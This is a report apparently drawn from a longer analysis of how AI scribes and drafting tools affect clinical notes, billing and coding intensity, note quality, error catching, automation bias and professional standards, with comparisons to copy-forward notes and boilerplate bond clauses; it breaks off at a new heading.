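Billing is the clearest case in which a change in the record has consequences. American insurers pay more for more complex visits, and the clinical note has to support the level billed. If an AI scribe records more of what happened, coding intensity (the share of visits that doctors bill at the higher-paid levels) may rise because the bills are more accurate. It may also rise through upcoding, billing for more complexity than the patient's condition or care justified.

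Notes written with AI scribes are longer in some settings and shorter in others. *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* (Castro, McCoy and colleagues, 2026) compared 20,302 notes from annual check-ups in Massachusetts. Notes by AI scribes averaged 13,629 characters, compared with 7,932 for notes that clinicians wrote without a scribe in the same period. Human scribes wrote the longest notes, at 16,252 characters. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* found that notes in an emergency department were about 690 characters shorter with an AI scribe, after adjusting for differences between patients. Emergency notes without a scribe were already long, at about 11,000 characters.

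Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* looks at billing in six large health systems that had publicly announced their use of AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of new-patient visits billed at the top two levels rose by 13.5 to 19.5 percentage points, depending on the system. For established patients, it rose by 7.4 to 11.8 points. Trilliant, which ACDIS's *AI scribes indicate a shift in coding intensity and reimbursement* describes as a market intelligence company, thinks better recording is the likely cause and argues that fraud would require a conspiracy among unrelated health systems or their software suppliers. That argument is weak because companies that each sell a product to raise revenue could push bills up without coordinating.

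Trilliant's analysis can't show that scribes caused the increase, because it had no comparison group of health systems without scribes and its data start years before most hospitals adopted them. New rules in 2021 also based the level of a visit on medical decision-making or total time, with less emphasis on the recorded history and examination. Coding intensity was rising elsewhere too. In an earlier Trilliant analysis, the share of physician office visits billed under one higher-level code grew from 38.5 to 45.0 percent between 2018 and 2023.

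Blue Health Intelligence, a data company, blames AI more directly. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, whose member insurers pay the bills in question, is one of the company's owners (BenefitsPRO, 2026). *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) uses these insurers' hospital claims from April 2022 to March 2025. In the tenth of hospitals with the fastest growth, the share of admissions coded as complex rose from 46.8 to 59.8 percent, compared with a rise from 51.2 to 55.4 percent in the rest. The gap is this large partly because the researchers selected the first group for its fast growth.

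They then looked for diagnoses that lacked matching treatment, and settled on anaemia from blood loss in childbirth. In the hospitals where this code increased most, it rose from 4.0 to 12.3 percent of maternity admissions, while transfusions rose only from 0.8 to 1.2 percent. In the other hospitals, the code rose only from 7.9 to 8.2 percent. The fast-growing hospitals started at about half the others' rate, so catching up would explain about half of their increase. The lack of transfusions is also less suspicious than it sounds, because only 1.1 percent of maternity patients in the other hospitals had one, which means at most about one in seven patients with the anaemia code did.

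An audit provides stronger evidence of upcoding. At one hospital system, the share of maternity admissions with the anaemia code rose from 2.9 to 23.5 percent in two years. When an insurer reviewed the charts with its own obstetrician, fewer than 20 percent of the cases met the clinical criteria. But the insurer chose an extreme case, and the audit does not establish that AI produced the codes. Throughout the analysis, the evidence linking AI to coding comes from timing, surveys of hospitals and press releases. Wennberg and colleagues also cite research showing that coding intensity rose between 2012 and 2019, before hospitals had generative AI.

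Headlines about these results can easily leave out this uncertainty. Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing* says that about $663 million in inpatient spending "may be tied to" AI coding tools, and that more aggressive outpatient coding could have cost $1.67 billion or more. The first figure is a national projection, according to Becker's *Hospital AI billing tools may be driving up healthcare costs by billions*. HFMA (2026), the hospital finance association, reported the total as $2.3 billion in spending that AI coding "drove".

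Hospitals reject the accusation. The American Hospital Association's fact sheet *Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity* (2026) argues that patients are older and sicker, that simpler cases have moved to outpatient clinics, and that coding rules have changed. It adds that insurers have exaggerated their own members' illnesses to increase government payments. The association represents the hospitals that receive the extra money, but its explanations could account for some of the general increase. Moving the simplest hospital cases to clinics could raise average complexity in both places, if those patients are sicker than the clinics' usual ones. But an ageing population is a poor explanation for why a childbirth diagnosis tripled in some hospitals and stayed flat in others.

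In July 2026, GAO, which works for Congress and has no money at stake, called the overall effect on health spending uncertain. It found few independent studies of the tools' accuracy and noted that mistakes could lead to underpayment as well as overpayment. Its assessment is a short technology briefing and doesn't include its own estimate.

### Why the bills cannot settle the dispute

Suppose a clinic bills 40 of every 100 visits at a high level before it adopts an AI scribe, and 55 afterwards. If 55 visits qualified all along, the doctors used to undercharge and the new bills are correct. If only 40 qualified, the clinic now overcharges for 15. The claims look the same in both cases. The number of visits that qualify may also have changed, for example because doctors who no longer type have time to deal with a second problem.

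*Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) compared changes in billing for 698 physicians at the University of California, San Francisco, who adopted an AI scribe with changes for 867 who did not. The comparison group helps to rule out other causes, such as ageing and new coding rules. The two groups had followed similar trends beforehand. Adopters went on to bill 1.81 more relative value units (the units used to value a physician's work) a week. At Medicare rates this is $3,044 a year, far below the $13,000 per clinician that, according to Wennberg and colleagues, one vendor advertises.

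A UCSF study found that billing rose 5.8 percent and visits rose 2.8 percent among physicians who used an AI scribe. About half of the gain came from more visits, and the rest from billing more per visit. The physicians chose whether to use the scribe, so those who did may have differed from those who did not in other ways. The study does not show whether the higher bills per visit reflect more care, better records or upcoding.

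Insurers did not reject more of the adopters' claims. According to Becker's *AI scribes boost RVUs, but may increase costs*, an editorial published with the study concluded that scribes can raise productivity "without compromising billing integrity". That conclusion goes too far, because an insurer that questions a claim will usually check it against the note, and in these cases an AI scribe drafted the note.

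Fuller notes do not always lead to more diagnoses on the bill. In Castro and colleagues' study, notes by AI scribes recorded more psychiatric symptoms than notes written without one, but only 9 percent of visits with an AI scribe had a depression code, compared with 12 percent of visits without a scribe. Patients in both groups had the same average score on a depression questionnaire. Castro and colleagues suggest that doctors may pay less attention to a symptom when software writes it down for them. However, fewer patients in the AI group had been diagnosed with depression in earlier years, and the study couldn't account for differences between the doctors.

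The best way to settle the dispute would be to have independent coders work from recordings of a random sample of visits, without seeing the bills. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Ambient AI scribes and the coding arms race*, recommend random audits that compare the audio with the signed note. Trilliant likewise argues that scribes leave a digital record of every visit for insurers to check, though insurers can't check recordings that the software has deleted.

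### How insurers change what a note must contain

Insurers have already acted without such an audit. Dai and colleagues report that in October 2025 Cigna began lowering many claims at the top two levels by one level unless the documentation clearly supported the higher one. Aetna Better Health has conducted similar reviews. *AI Coding Dispute Intensifies as Payers Challenge Rising Hospital Charges* (Gale, 2026) reports that insurers now use AI to audit claims and issue denials. The American Hospital Association complains that some insurers cut payments without looking at the medical records, and that they often reverse these decisions on appeal.

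A rule like Cigna's affects even doctors who have never used a scribe. Suppose a doctor sees 1,000 patients a year whose care qualifies for a high billing level, but writes notes too brief to prove it in 400 cases. Trilliant gives $10 to $40 as an example of the price difference between levels. At $25, the doctor would lose $10,000 a year for the same care. The doctor could avoid the loss by writing longer notes in the evening or buying an AI scribe. In *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era*, some clinicians doubted that AI scribes let them see more patients but still credited them with capturing the language that payment rules require.

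Insurers may also cut base rates once fuller notes are common. Dai and colleagues warn that late adopters could then miss the temporary gain and still face the lower rates. Small practices, which can least afford the software, are most at risk. They would feel pressure to use a scribe to protect their income, even if nobody had shown that longer notes help patients. After a few years, an expert witness who compared notes across the specialty would find the extra detail in most of them. The expert might then call a short note substandard because it lacks details that doctors originally added to satisfy insurers.

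## Whether professionals do better work from AI drafts and catch their errors

Insurers may pay more for a longer note even if it is no better. Medical researchers have mostly measured outcomes that are easier to assess than quality. Ekstrom (2026), in *Beyond Time Saved*, examined six published evaluations of AI scribes in real clinics. Most measured time and clinicians' satisfaction, and none made a structured comparison between AI-written and human-written notes.

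### Time and workload in the scribe trials

The best evidence on time comes from randomized trials. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Paul Lukac and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, randomly assigned 238 physicians to one of two AI scribes or to their usual way of working. The trial ran from November 2024 to January 2025. Physicians given the Nabla scribe cut their time writing each note by 9.5 percent compared with the control group. Those given Microsoft's DAX Copilot cut it by 1.7 percent, which could easily be chance.

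UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that writing time fell by 41 seconds a note in the group given the Nabla scribe and by 18 seconds among physicians who had no scribe, a small gain of 23 seconds. Without a control group, the researchers would have credited the tool with nearly twice its real effect, which is a reason to distrust evaluations that only compare doctors with their own earlier records. The trial may still understate what the scribe can do, because physicians used it in only about three visits in ten. If the whole 23-second difference came from those visits, the scribe saved about 78 seconds in each.

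In another trial, Afshar and colleagues (2025) gave 66 practitioners an AI scribe in random order over 24 weeks. The scribe saved about 22 minutes of documentation a day, according to *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* (Wolfe and Welsh, 2026). Consultant360 reports that the quality of the notes did not decline.

Reviewers who pool the studies disagree about the size of the effect. Ekstrom cites a reduction in documentation workload of 0.71 standard deviations across 14 studies, though the literature is generally of low quality. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* puts the effect on documentation time at only 0.24, with a range from a large saving to an increase.

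Doctors seem to like scribes more than the time savings would explain. Physicians with DAX rated their workload about 40 points lower on a 400-point scale than the control group did, even though they saved hardly any time. At Kaiser Permanente, an American health system, more than 7,000 physicians reportedly saved nearly 16,000 hours in ten weeks, or about 14 minutes a week each, yet 70 percent of users reported less burnout. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* compares more than 1,800 clinicians who used scribes with 6,770 who did not, and concludes that the time saved probably doesn't fully explain the change in burnout.

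Some of the improvement may come from being given any help at all, since the physicians knew whether they had a scribe and reported their own well-being. But they may also be relieved not to have to type and memorize while a patient is talking.

### How raters score a note

Researchers often compare clinical notes using a version of the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument, or PDQI-9. A rater gives each note up to five points for each of several qualities, such as accuracy, thoroughness, usefulness, organization and succinctness. Studies of AI scribes may also score whether the note is free of invented content and bias. The total gives every quality the same weight, so a tidy note that omits a patient's allergy can outscore an untidy one that includes it.

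By this measure, AI drafts did slightly better than doctors' notes in an Australian outpatient trial. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, Memon, Brand and colleagues (2026) describe running an AI scribe silently during 18 consultations in 2024 while clinicians wrote their own notes as usual. The AI drafts averaged 37.06 points out of 40, and the clinicians' notes averaged 34.56. More than half of the difference came from thoroughness and organization. The clinicians' notes scored higher on accuracy, but only by three points in total across all 18 consultations. One senior clinician from the project team did all the scoring, so the result depends heavily on that person's taste and impartiality.

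In April 2026, Ashok Reddy and colleagues at the US Veterans Health Administration published the opposite result. They gave recordings of five staged primary care visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians. Thirty raters then scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them, as UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) explains. The human notes scored higher in every case. Federal Practitioner reports an especially large gap for a patient with acute low back pain, for whom the clinicians' notes averaged 43.8 points out of 50 and the scribes' notes 20.3.

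The human notes in these two studies probably differ as much as the AI ones. Memon and colleagues' clinicians wrote theirs during ordinary clinics, whereas Reddy's worked from a recording and had no patients waiting. An AI scribe could easily write better notes than a rushed doctor but still do worse than one with time to spare. Reddy's recordings also included accents, background noise and speech through a mask. His study has the stronger method, with more raters who did not know whether a human or an AI wrote each note. But a court would want to know what an ordinary clinician writes on a normal working day, and only Memon and colleagues' small Australian study measured that.

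Brunner, Morrissey and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties*, tested two AI scribes under deliberately difficult conditions in February 2025. Sixteen specialists saw actors playing patients, sometimes with an interpreter or a noisy interruption, and then scored the drafts. The average score was 36.2 out of 50, with the lowest marks for thoroughness. Cardiologists gave the lowest scores, averaging 32.0. They rely on earlier scans and blood tests, which these scribes had no access to and which doctors don't normally read aloud. The study had no human-written notes for comparison, so the scores show where the drafts were weak but not whether the specialists would have written better ones.

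All of these scores are for unedited drafts. Taylor Anderson, a clinical informatics fellow in Oregon, told Federal Practitioner that researchers had not examined "the postediting note that would actually go into the chart". An emergency department pilot by Morey and colleagues comes closer to examining that note, because doctors added their own text to the drafts. Wolfe and Welsh report that the pilot compared 426 visits with an AI scribe to 284 with a human scribe. The AI-scribe notes were similar in quality for adults but worse for children. With the AI scribe, doctors wrote more of the text themselves and spent 4.3 minutes in each adult patient's notes, compared with 1.8 minutes with a human scribe.

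The AI scribe thus left doctors with work that a human scribe had done. In another emergency department, doctors spent 28 percent less time on notes during a shift with an AI scribe than with ordinary documentation. Replacing human scribes with an AI scribe could therefore increase doctors' workload, even though the tool saves time elsewhere.

### What the drafts omit and what they invent

In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, assessed 356 of the 7,545 notes that an AI scribe drafted for them in July and August 2024. They found that 18 percent of the assessed drafts omitted something they would have written down and 11.5 percent contained something nobody had said. Another 9.3 percent misreported something that was said, for example by attributing it to the wrong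 person.

Inventions were more often dangerous than omissions, though less common. The physicians judged that 9 of the 41 inventions would put the patient at serious or imminent risk if left uncorrected, compared with 7 of the 64 omissions. One draft told a patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which the doctor had not proposed. Another left out the patient's account of weight loss and fatigue. In total, 5.3 percent of the drafts contained an error this serious. If that rate held for all 7,545 notes, the scribe would have produced about 400 such drafts in two months, or 13 for each physician.

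These physicians had volunteered to try the tool and were judging drafts of their own consultations from memory, typically about four hours later. They could not report an omission if they had also forgotten the remark. *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* avoids this problem by using simulated visits. Five scribes omitted or garbled an average of 26.3 percent of the key clinical elements, and omissions made up about three-quarters of the errors. The 26.3 percent is a share of pieces of information, while Taylor and colleagues counted notes, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. But omissions were the more common fault in both studies, and physicians in the UCLA trial reported omissions and wrong pronouns most often.

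A detail invented by the AI can also hide a question that was never asked. One of the cancer and blood specialists in Brunner and colleagues' study complained that a draft listed the patient's allergies as "none" when nobody had asked about them. A blank would have prompted the next doctor to ask, but "none" suggests that someone already has.

The language models behind these scribes date from 2024 or early 2025. Current models are much stronger, so they probably invent less and may be better at identifying which remarks matter. Access to the patient's earlier records would help with the cardiologists' complaint, but no model can record a finding that the doctor never says aloud.

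### Experiments with legal work

In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) randomly assigned law students to complete realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4, and graded the results without knowing who had used it. Students with GPT-4 worked much faster, but the quality of their work improved only slightly and inconsistently. Where quality did improve, the weakest students gained the most.

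Schwarcz and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with newer tools in *AI-Powered Lawyering*. Upper-level law students completed six tasks, including a persuasive letter and an analysis of a complaint. They worked without AI, with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, or with Vincent AI, a legal tool that searches for sources and bases its answers on them. This time both tools significantly improved the quality of the students' work. They also raised productivity in five of the six tasks, by about 34 to 140 percent with o1-preview and 38 to 115 percent with Vincent.

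The two tools differed in how often they led students into error. Students who used o1-preview produced deeper analysis, but some of it contained invented material. Students who used Vincent submitted about as much invented material as those who had no AI. So the tool's design, as well as the user's care, affects whether a false citation reaches the final document. Since o1-preview dates from September 2024, current models should produce deeper analysis and invent less.

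These experiments come close to the evidence that supporters of a duty to use AI would need. They also show how quickly the answer can change, since the results with GPT-4 offered little support for such a duty and the results with its successors offered a good deal. But the participants were students. An experienced litigator starts from a higher level and may gain less, as the stronger students did with GPT-4. Students also have no client whose facts they have known for months, and no opponent who will search the brief for mistakes.

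### How many errors doctors catch

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that reviewers often rated AI-drafted replies to patients as at least as informative and clear as clinicians' own. But drafts can score well on average and still include an occasional bad one, which the patient depends on the doctor to notice.

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested this directly. They asked 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore and Washington area to review 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, edit the drafts as they saw fit and "send" them. Four of the drafts contained significant errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists:

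- a wrongly spelled medication name
- out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognize urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* found that 20 physicians missed, on average, the errors in two-thirds of the faulty drafts. Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 physicians, and only one physician corrected all four. Depending on the message, 35 to 45 percent of the physicians sent the faulty draft unchanged.

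If at least 13 physicians missed an error and at most nine sent the draft unedited, then at least four changed something else in the draft and left the error in. Editing is therefore poor evidence that a doctor has checked the facts. A hospital that tracks how many words its doctors change could mistake rewording for fact-checking.

Most of the physicians were happy with the tool. Nineteen found the drafts helpful, 18 trusted them and 15 thought them safe to use. All but one of the physicians had just sent at least one faulty reply, including at least 14 of the 15 who thought the drafts safe.

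With only 20 participants, the rates are uncertain. If 13 physicians missed an error, the true share in a larger group could plausibly be from about 41 to 85 percent. The experiment also had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how often these physicians would have made similar mistakes in their own replies, or missed them in a colleague's. In practice, doctors might do better because they know the patient and could face a complaint, but they might do worse because dangerous errors are presumably much rarer than four in 18, and people who rarely find errors tend to stop looking for them. Biro and colleagues suspect that the good drafts had already had this effect during the experiment.

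Review can work much better than this. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in health care, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. A misheard word often makes a sentence look odd, which helps the reviewer notice the error. But the drafted reply about a stomach bug reads well, so the reviewer has to go back to the mother's message to see that it is wrong.

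Thorough review also takes time. *For the record* describes a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note, about as long as the UCLA physicians spent writing a note before the trial began. The two groups had different patients and software, but the comparison suggests that careful checking could use up most of the time that a scribe saves. A doctor in Memon and colleagues' trial said that double-checking a doubtful draft could take as long as writing the note.

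Doctors vary widely in how much they edit AI drafts. In Taylor and colleagues' pilot, one physician changed an average of 1.9 percent of the words in a draft and another changed 69.3 percent, while about 15 percent of the drafts went through unedited. Among 141 British family doctors who use AI scribes, 41 percent said they correct nearly every note and 16 percent said they correct a tenth or fewer. *Ambient AI in primary care* doesn't establish which group is right, since their tools and patients may differ. An expert witness asked how carefully most doctors check AI drafts would struggle to describe a common practice.

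### Whether experience protects against a wrong suggestion

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested whether experts' knowledge protects them from this bias. They had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and place each in a standard category according to how suspicious it looked. Each image came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed was from an AI system. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong.

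| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to reach the right answer, but they still failed more than half the time. A clinic could use these figures to decide which radiologists need a second reader. A hospital can't judge how well its junior doctors catch errors by watching them work with correct drafts, because they do about as well as senior doctors on those.

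Categorizing an image is a narrower task than checking a page of prose, and a suggested category is harder to ignore than one sentence among forty. But the finding fits with other studies. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews research in which radiologists also did worse when an AI system missed a cancer. A missed cancer resembles an omission from a note, since in both cases the software doesn't draw attention to where the reader should look. In another trial in the review, wrong advice from a language model misled physicians despite their training in AI. Sánchez treats these findings as signals because they come from single or limited studies.

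Professionals can also go wrong by trusting AI too little. Sánchez describes a randomized trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. Many of the physicians evidently failed to get the good advice GPT-4 could have given them, or didn't follow it. Telling professionals to be more sceptical would therefore remove some errors and add others. They need to disagree with the tool when it is wrong, and counting their edits or asking how much they trust it doesn't show whether they do.

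### Whether people lose the skill to judge a draft

Doctors check drafts against their sense of what a good note contains, which most of them acquired by writing thousands of notes. If drafting tools take over the writing, that sense might fade in experienced doctors and never develop in new ones. The loss would matter even if the software worked well, because doctors have to check its drafts without its help.

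The most often cited evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can highlight suspicious areas on the screen. A 2025 study compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after their clinics began using it routinely. The share in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent.

That is a large drop, but the study can't establish its cause because it did not assign doctors or patients at random. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. Sánchez therefore also treats the study as a signal. The study measured performance without the software, whereas other trials show a clear gain with it, including one in which the detection rate rose from 40.4 to 54.8 percent. Patients may be better off overall even if doctors become dependent on the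 software, provided it is nearly always switched on.

The closest study on drafting involved medical students at Yale. In May 2025, Talwalkar, Wright and colleagues (*Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe*, 2026) asked first-year students to write a note on a simulated patient. Forty-seven of them then received an AI draft of the same consultation and wrote a second version, using whatever they liked from the draft. Older students scored both versions without knowing which one had been written with the AI draft.

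The scores barely changed except on the opening of the note, which is supposed to give the patient's main complaint and how long it has lasted. Only 8 of the 47 AI drafts included the duration there. After the students had seen the drafts, the number who wrote a fully acceptable opening fell from 21 to 16, and the number who wrote an unacceptable one rose from 3 to 7. A few students apparently replaced a correct sentence of their own with a shorter and worse one. The result is on the edge of statistical significance, and with ten parts of the note to compare, one such result could be chance. But it is consistent with students anchoring on the AI drafts, even after writing a correct opening themselves.

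Three-quarters of the students with the lowest-scoring first notes improved, and two-thirds of those with the highest-scoring got worse. AI might help weak writers and harm strong ones, or the changes might equally be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low scores to move towards the average on a second measurement.

The students had to form their own view before they saw the draft, and Talwalkar and colleagues suggest this may explain why it did so little harm. In most clinics the draft comes first, so the result is less reassuring there. Each student also saw only one draft, so the study can't show what happens to people who learn to write notes by correcting a scribe's.

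Researchers would have to follow trainees for years to find out. Ekstrom proposes comparing training programmes that use scribes with programmes that don't. Such a study should ask both groups to write notes without help and to check drafts with known gaps, because people might lose one ability and keep the other. An editor can spot a weak argument without being able to write a good one, and some doctors who can no longer write a neat note from memory may still notice when a draft leaves out an allergy.

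### Better drafts and weaker checking

The number of errors that reach a signed document depends on how many the draft contains and how many the professional catches, and these can move in opposite directions. The table uses Taylor and colleagues' figure of 53 drafts in 1,000 with a serious error, along with a hypothetical improved scribe that makes half as many. The one-third catch rate comes from Biro and colleagues, and the other catch rates are invented.

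| Scribe and reader | Faulty drafts per 1,000 | Share caught | Faulty signed notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 scribe, careful reader | 53 | 90% | 5 |
| Improved scribe, same reader after relaxing | 27 | 75% | 7 |
| 2024 scribe, reader like Biro's physicians | 53 | 33% | 35 |
| Improved scribe, reader who no longer checks | 27 | 0% | 27 |

The careful doctor's notes get worse even though the scribe is twice as good, because a small loss of attention lets through more errors than the better drafts remove. The less careful doctor's notes improve even if that doctor stops checking altogether. Declining attention therefore does the most damage among professionals who used to check best, and a profession that already checks badly has more to gain from better software than from urging its members to read closely.

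Suppose handwritten notes had contained 40 serious errors per 1,000. Every row in the table would then be an improvement on handwriting, and a supporter of mandatory scribes could fairly say that patients were safer. Yet in the last row, nobody would catch any of the remaining errors. Supporters of AI drafting and people who fear a decline in care could therefore both describe the same clinic accurately.

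This calculation lacks the real rate for handwritten notes. The catch rate is easier to measure, because a hospital could occasionally insert a known error into a draft, see whether the doctor removes it, and correct the note before anyone relies on it.

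## Whether templates and decision support changed earlier standards

AI drafting tools are too new for anyone to have seen them change a professional standard. But doctors have copied old notes and lawyers have copied old contracts for decades, and hospitals have long used software that suggests what to prescribe, so these practices have had time to become habits. The useful questions about each are who adopted it, what became normal afterwards, whether anyone judged the result to be good, and whether the profession could return to its earlier practice.

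### Copied and templated clinical notes

Electronic records let a doctor produce a note without typing most of it. With copy-forward, the doctor opens an earlier note, updates whatever has changed and signs the result as a new note. A template is a form with preset headings and phrases, and the software may fill in parts of it, such as the list of medicines, from elsewhere in the record. Both methods save time but can leave false statements in the note. For example, suppose a doctor writes on Monday that a patient is waiting for a scan, and the scan takes place on Tuesday. If the note is copied forward on Wednesday and nobody changes that sentence, the new note will be wrong.

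*Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) measured copying in 104 million notes from Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system. It counted any run of ten words as duplicate if the same run had already appeared in that patient's record. By this measure, 50.1 percent of the text was duplicate. Doctors, nurses and therapists all copied text, and nearly half of the duplicate text came from a note by someone else. In the common types of note tracked over time, the duplicate share rose from 33.0 percent in 2015 to 54.2 percent in 2020.

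The real rise was probably less steep, because the notes in the study begin in January 2015, and anything a doctor copied that year from a 2014 note would have looked new. *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* (Rule, Bedrick and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem by comparing each note only with the same author's previous note on the same patient, and leaving out notes that had none. Across nearly three million outpatient notes from Oregon Health & Science University, the median length grew from 401 words in 2009 to 642 in 2018. Among the million or so notes that could be compared with an earlier one, the typical share of repeated text rose from 47.9 to 58.8 percent.

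Templates contributed more text to notes than copying did, although copying gets most of the blame for long notes. In 2018, 55.9 percent of the Oregon clinicians' average note came from templates, 14.7 percent was copied, and only 29.4 percent was typed. Rule and colleagues warn that a template can insert normal examination findings that nobody observed. An AI draft has the same fault when it lists allergies as "none" and nobody asked about them.

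Newer staff also wrote longer notes. After adjusting for specialty, experience and type of visit, Rule and colleagues estimate that a clinician who joined in 2018 would write notes 26 percent longer than those a colleague who joined in 2005 would write in the same year. They don't know why, but one explanation is that newcomers learned from the notes they found when they arrived, as the drift argument predicts, while longer-serving staff partly kept their earlier habits.

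Few clinicians seem to have decided that the new notes were better. *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record* (Corby, 2025) reports interviews with 22 clinicians and students at the same Oregon university, all of whom said that copying can introduce errors. One called the tools "a survival mechanism", and another thought that whatever doctors sign should be their own work. They had mostly picked up the practice from colleagues. Some trainee doctors encouraged medical students to copy, while some senior staff told them not to. The interviewees were volunteers, so they may have felt more strongly about copying than most. But if their view is common, copy-forward could pass a strict custom test because everyone uses it, and still fail under section 5 of the American restatement because colleagues doubt it.

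Copying also has a reasonable defence. Steinkamp and colleagues call it a "rational response" to records that require a separate document for every visit and every author. Copying an old diagnosis into a new note keeps it where the next reader will see it, while a ban could leave it buried among hundreds of earlier notes. The researchers would prefer a single shared document that staff update, with a record of changes. Two of the three are affiliated with health-software companies, so they may have a commercial interest in a redesign, but the problem they describe is real.

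American billing rules are another possible explanation for long notes. Before the 2021 reform, doctors had to record specified parts of the history and examination to justify a higher fee, which gave them a reason to write long notes whatever tools they used. The reform let researchers see whether notes would shrink. One of them, writing for Penn LDI, a health policy institute, reports that more than 300,000 clinicians quickly began to bill for more complex visits, but their notes "stayed stubbornly long".

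Even so, the old billing rules may well have made notes long in the first place. The researchers had only four months of data from after the change, and Medical Economics reports that the government had expected it to save an average of just 19 seconds a visit. The templates that doctors built to satisfy the rules would also still have been in the software after the rules had gone. Redesigning the template looks more promising than allowing doctors to write less. Rule and colleagues cite a study at several hospitals in which trainee doctors wrote shorter and better notes after receiving a standard template and some teaching.

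### A contract clause that lawyers could not explain

Lawyers rarely write a contract from scratch. They start from a precedent, the text of an earlier deal, and wording that a whole market reuses becomes boilerplate. Reusing old wording is often sensible. Choi, Scott and Gulati (2021) point out in *Investigating the Contract Production Process* that it reflects more experience than any one drafter has, because many people have already looked for its defects.

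The best-known failure of this process involves the *pari passu* clause in bonds that governments sell to foreign investors. The clause, whose Latin name means "on an equal footing", provides that the government's debts rank equally. In *Elliott v Peru* (2000), the investment fund Elliott had refused to join a restructuring of Peru's debt. A Belgian court, which had heard only Elliott's side, unexpectedly interpreted the clause to mean that Peru could not pay its other creditors without also paying Elliott. On that reading, one investor who rejected a deal could block payments to all those who had accepted it.

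Gulati and Scott (2012), in *The Three and a Half Minute Transaction*, found that nobody had tried to clarify the clause in over 90 percent of later bond contracts, although rewriting it was the obvious response. A review of their book in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, reports that most of the lawyers they interviewed could not coherently explain the clause's origin, purpose or meaning. Senior specialists contradicted one another, and one mid-level associate admitted that "we don't understand at all" most of what they mark up and send round.

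The book's title comes from a practitioner's description of an expensive new system for generating contracts. A junior lawyer enters a few details, such as the type of issuer and which side the firm represents, and the computer produces a standard contract. The whole job takes three and a half minutes. Lawyers had already been copying the clause for many years, so the software didn't create the problem. But partners had once taught juniors by explaining their changes to a draft, and juniors were losing that training.

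The lawyers gave several reasons for leaving the clause alone. Nobody was paying them to research it, and clients distrusted unfamiliar wording. Some feared that changing the clause would look like admitting that the Belgian court had read it correctly. Most also thought the court was wrong. That was their best excuse, but later litigation, including a case against Argentina, suggested that other judges might agree with the Belgian court. If a client had sued, the lawyers could have shown that nearly everyone used the clause, but they would have struggled to explain why. The Hong Kong solicitors in *Edward Wong* followed an equally common practice and still lost, although the danger in theirs was much easier to see.

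Lawyers do sometimes change boilerplate quickly. In 2009 leading lawyers in London and New York called for adding a few words to another standard clause, the one that specifies which law governs a bond. Without them, the clause might not cover related claims such as fraud. Choi, Scott and Gulati found some version of these words in 20 percent of English-law government bonds from 2000 to 2008 and in 89 percent from 2009 to 2020. Among New York-law bonds, the share did not exceed 5 percent in any year.

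Choi and colleagues attribute the difference to how firms produce contracts. Large London firms have research departments that revise the standard forms, and industry committees that agree on new wording. In New York, individual partners tend to keep their own precedents, and firms do the research only if a client will pay. The explanation is plausible, but the English lawyers were also responding to a new European regulation, which may have been harder to ignore than the two journal articles that alerted New York lawyers. The sample was also small, with 16 to 35 bonds a year across both markets. *Revising Boilerplate* (Choi, Scott and Gulati, 2020) gives preliminary support for the explanation from a different clause, which lawyers revised widely after industry events showed that others were about to do the same.

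If someone at a law firm has the time and authority to maintain a drafting tool's standard wording, a correction can reach every new contract. Otherwise, each lawyer will probably accept the old clause because it was in the last deal.

### Why a default changes practice more than advice

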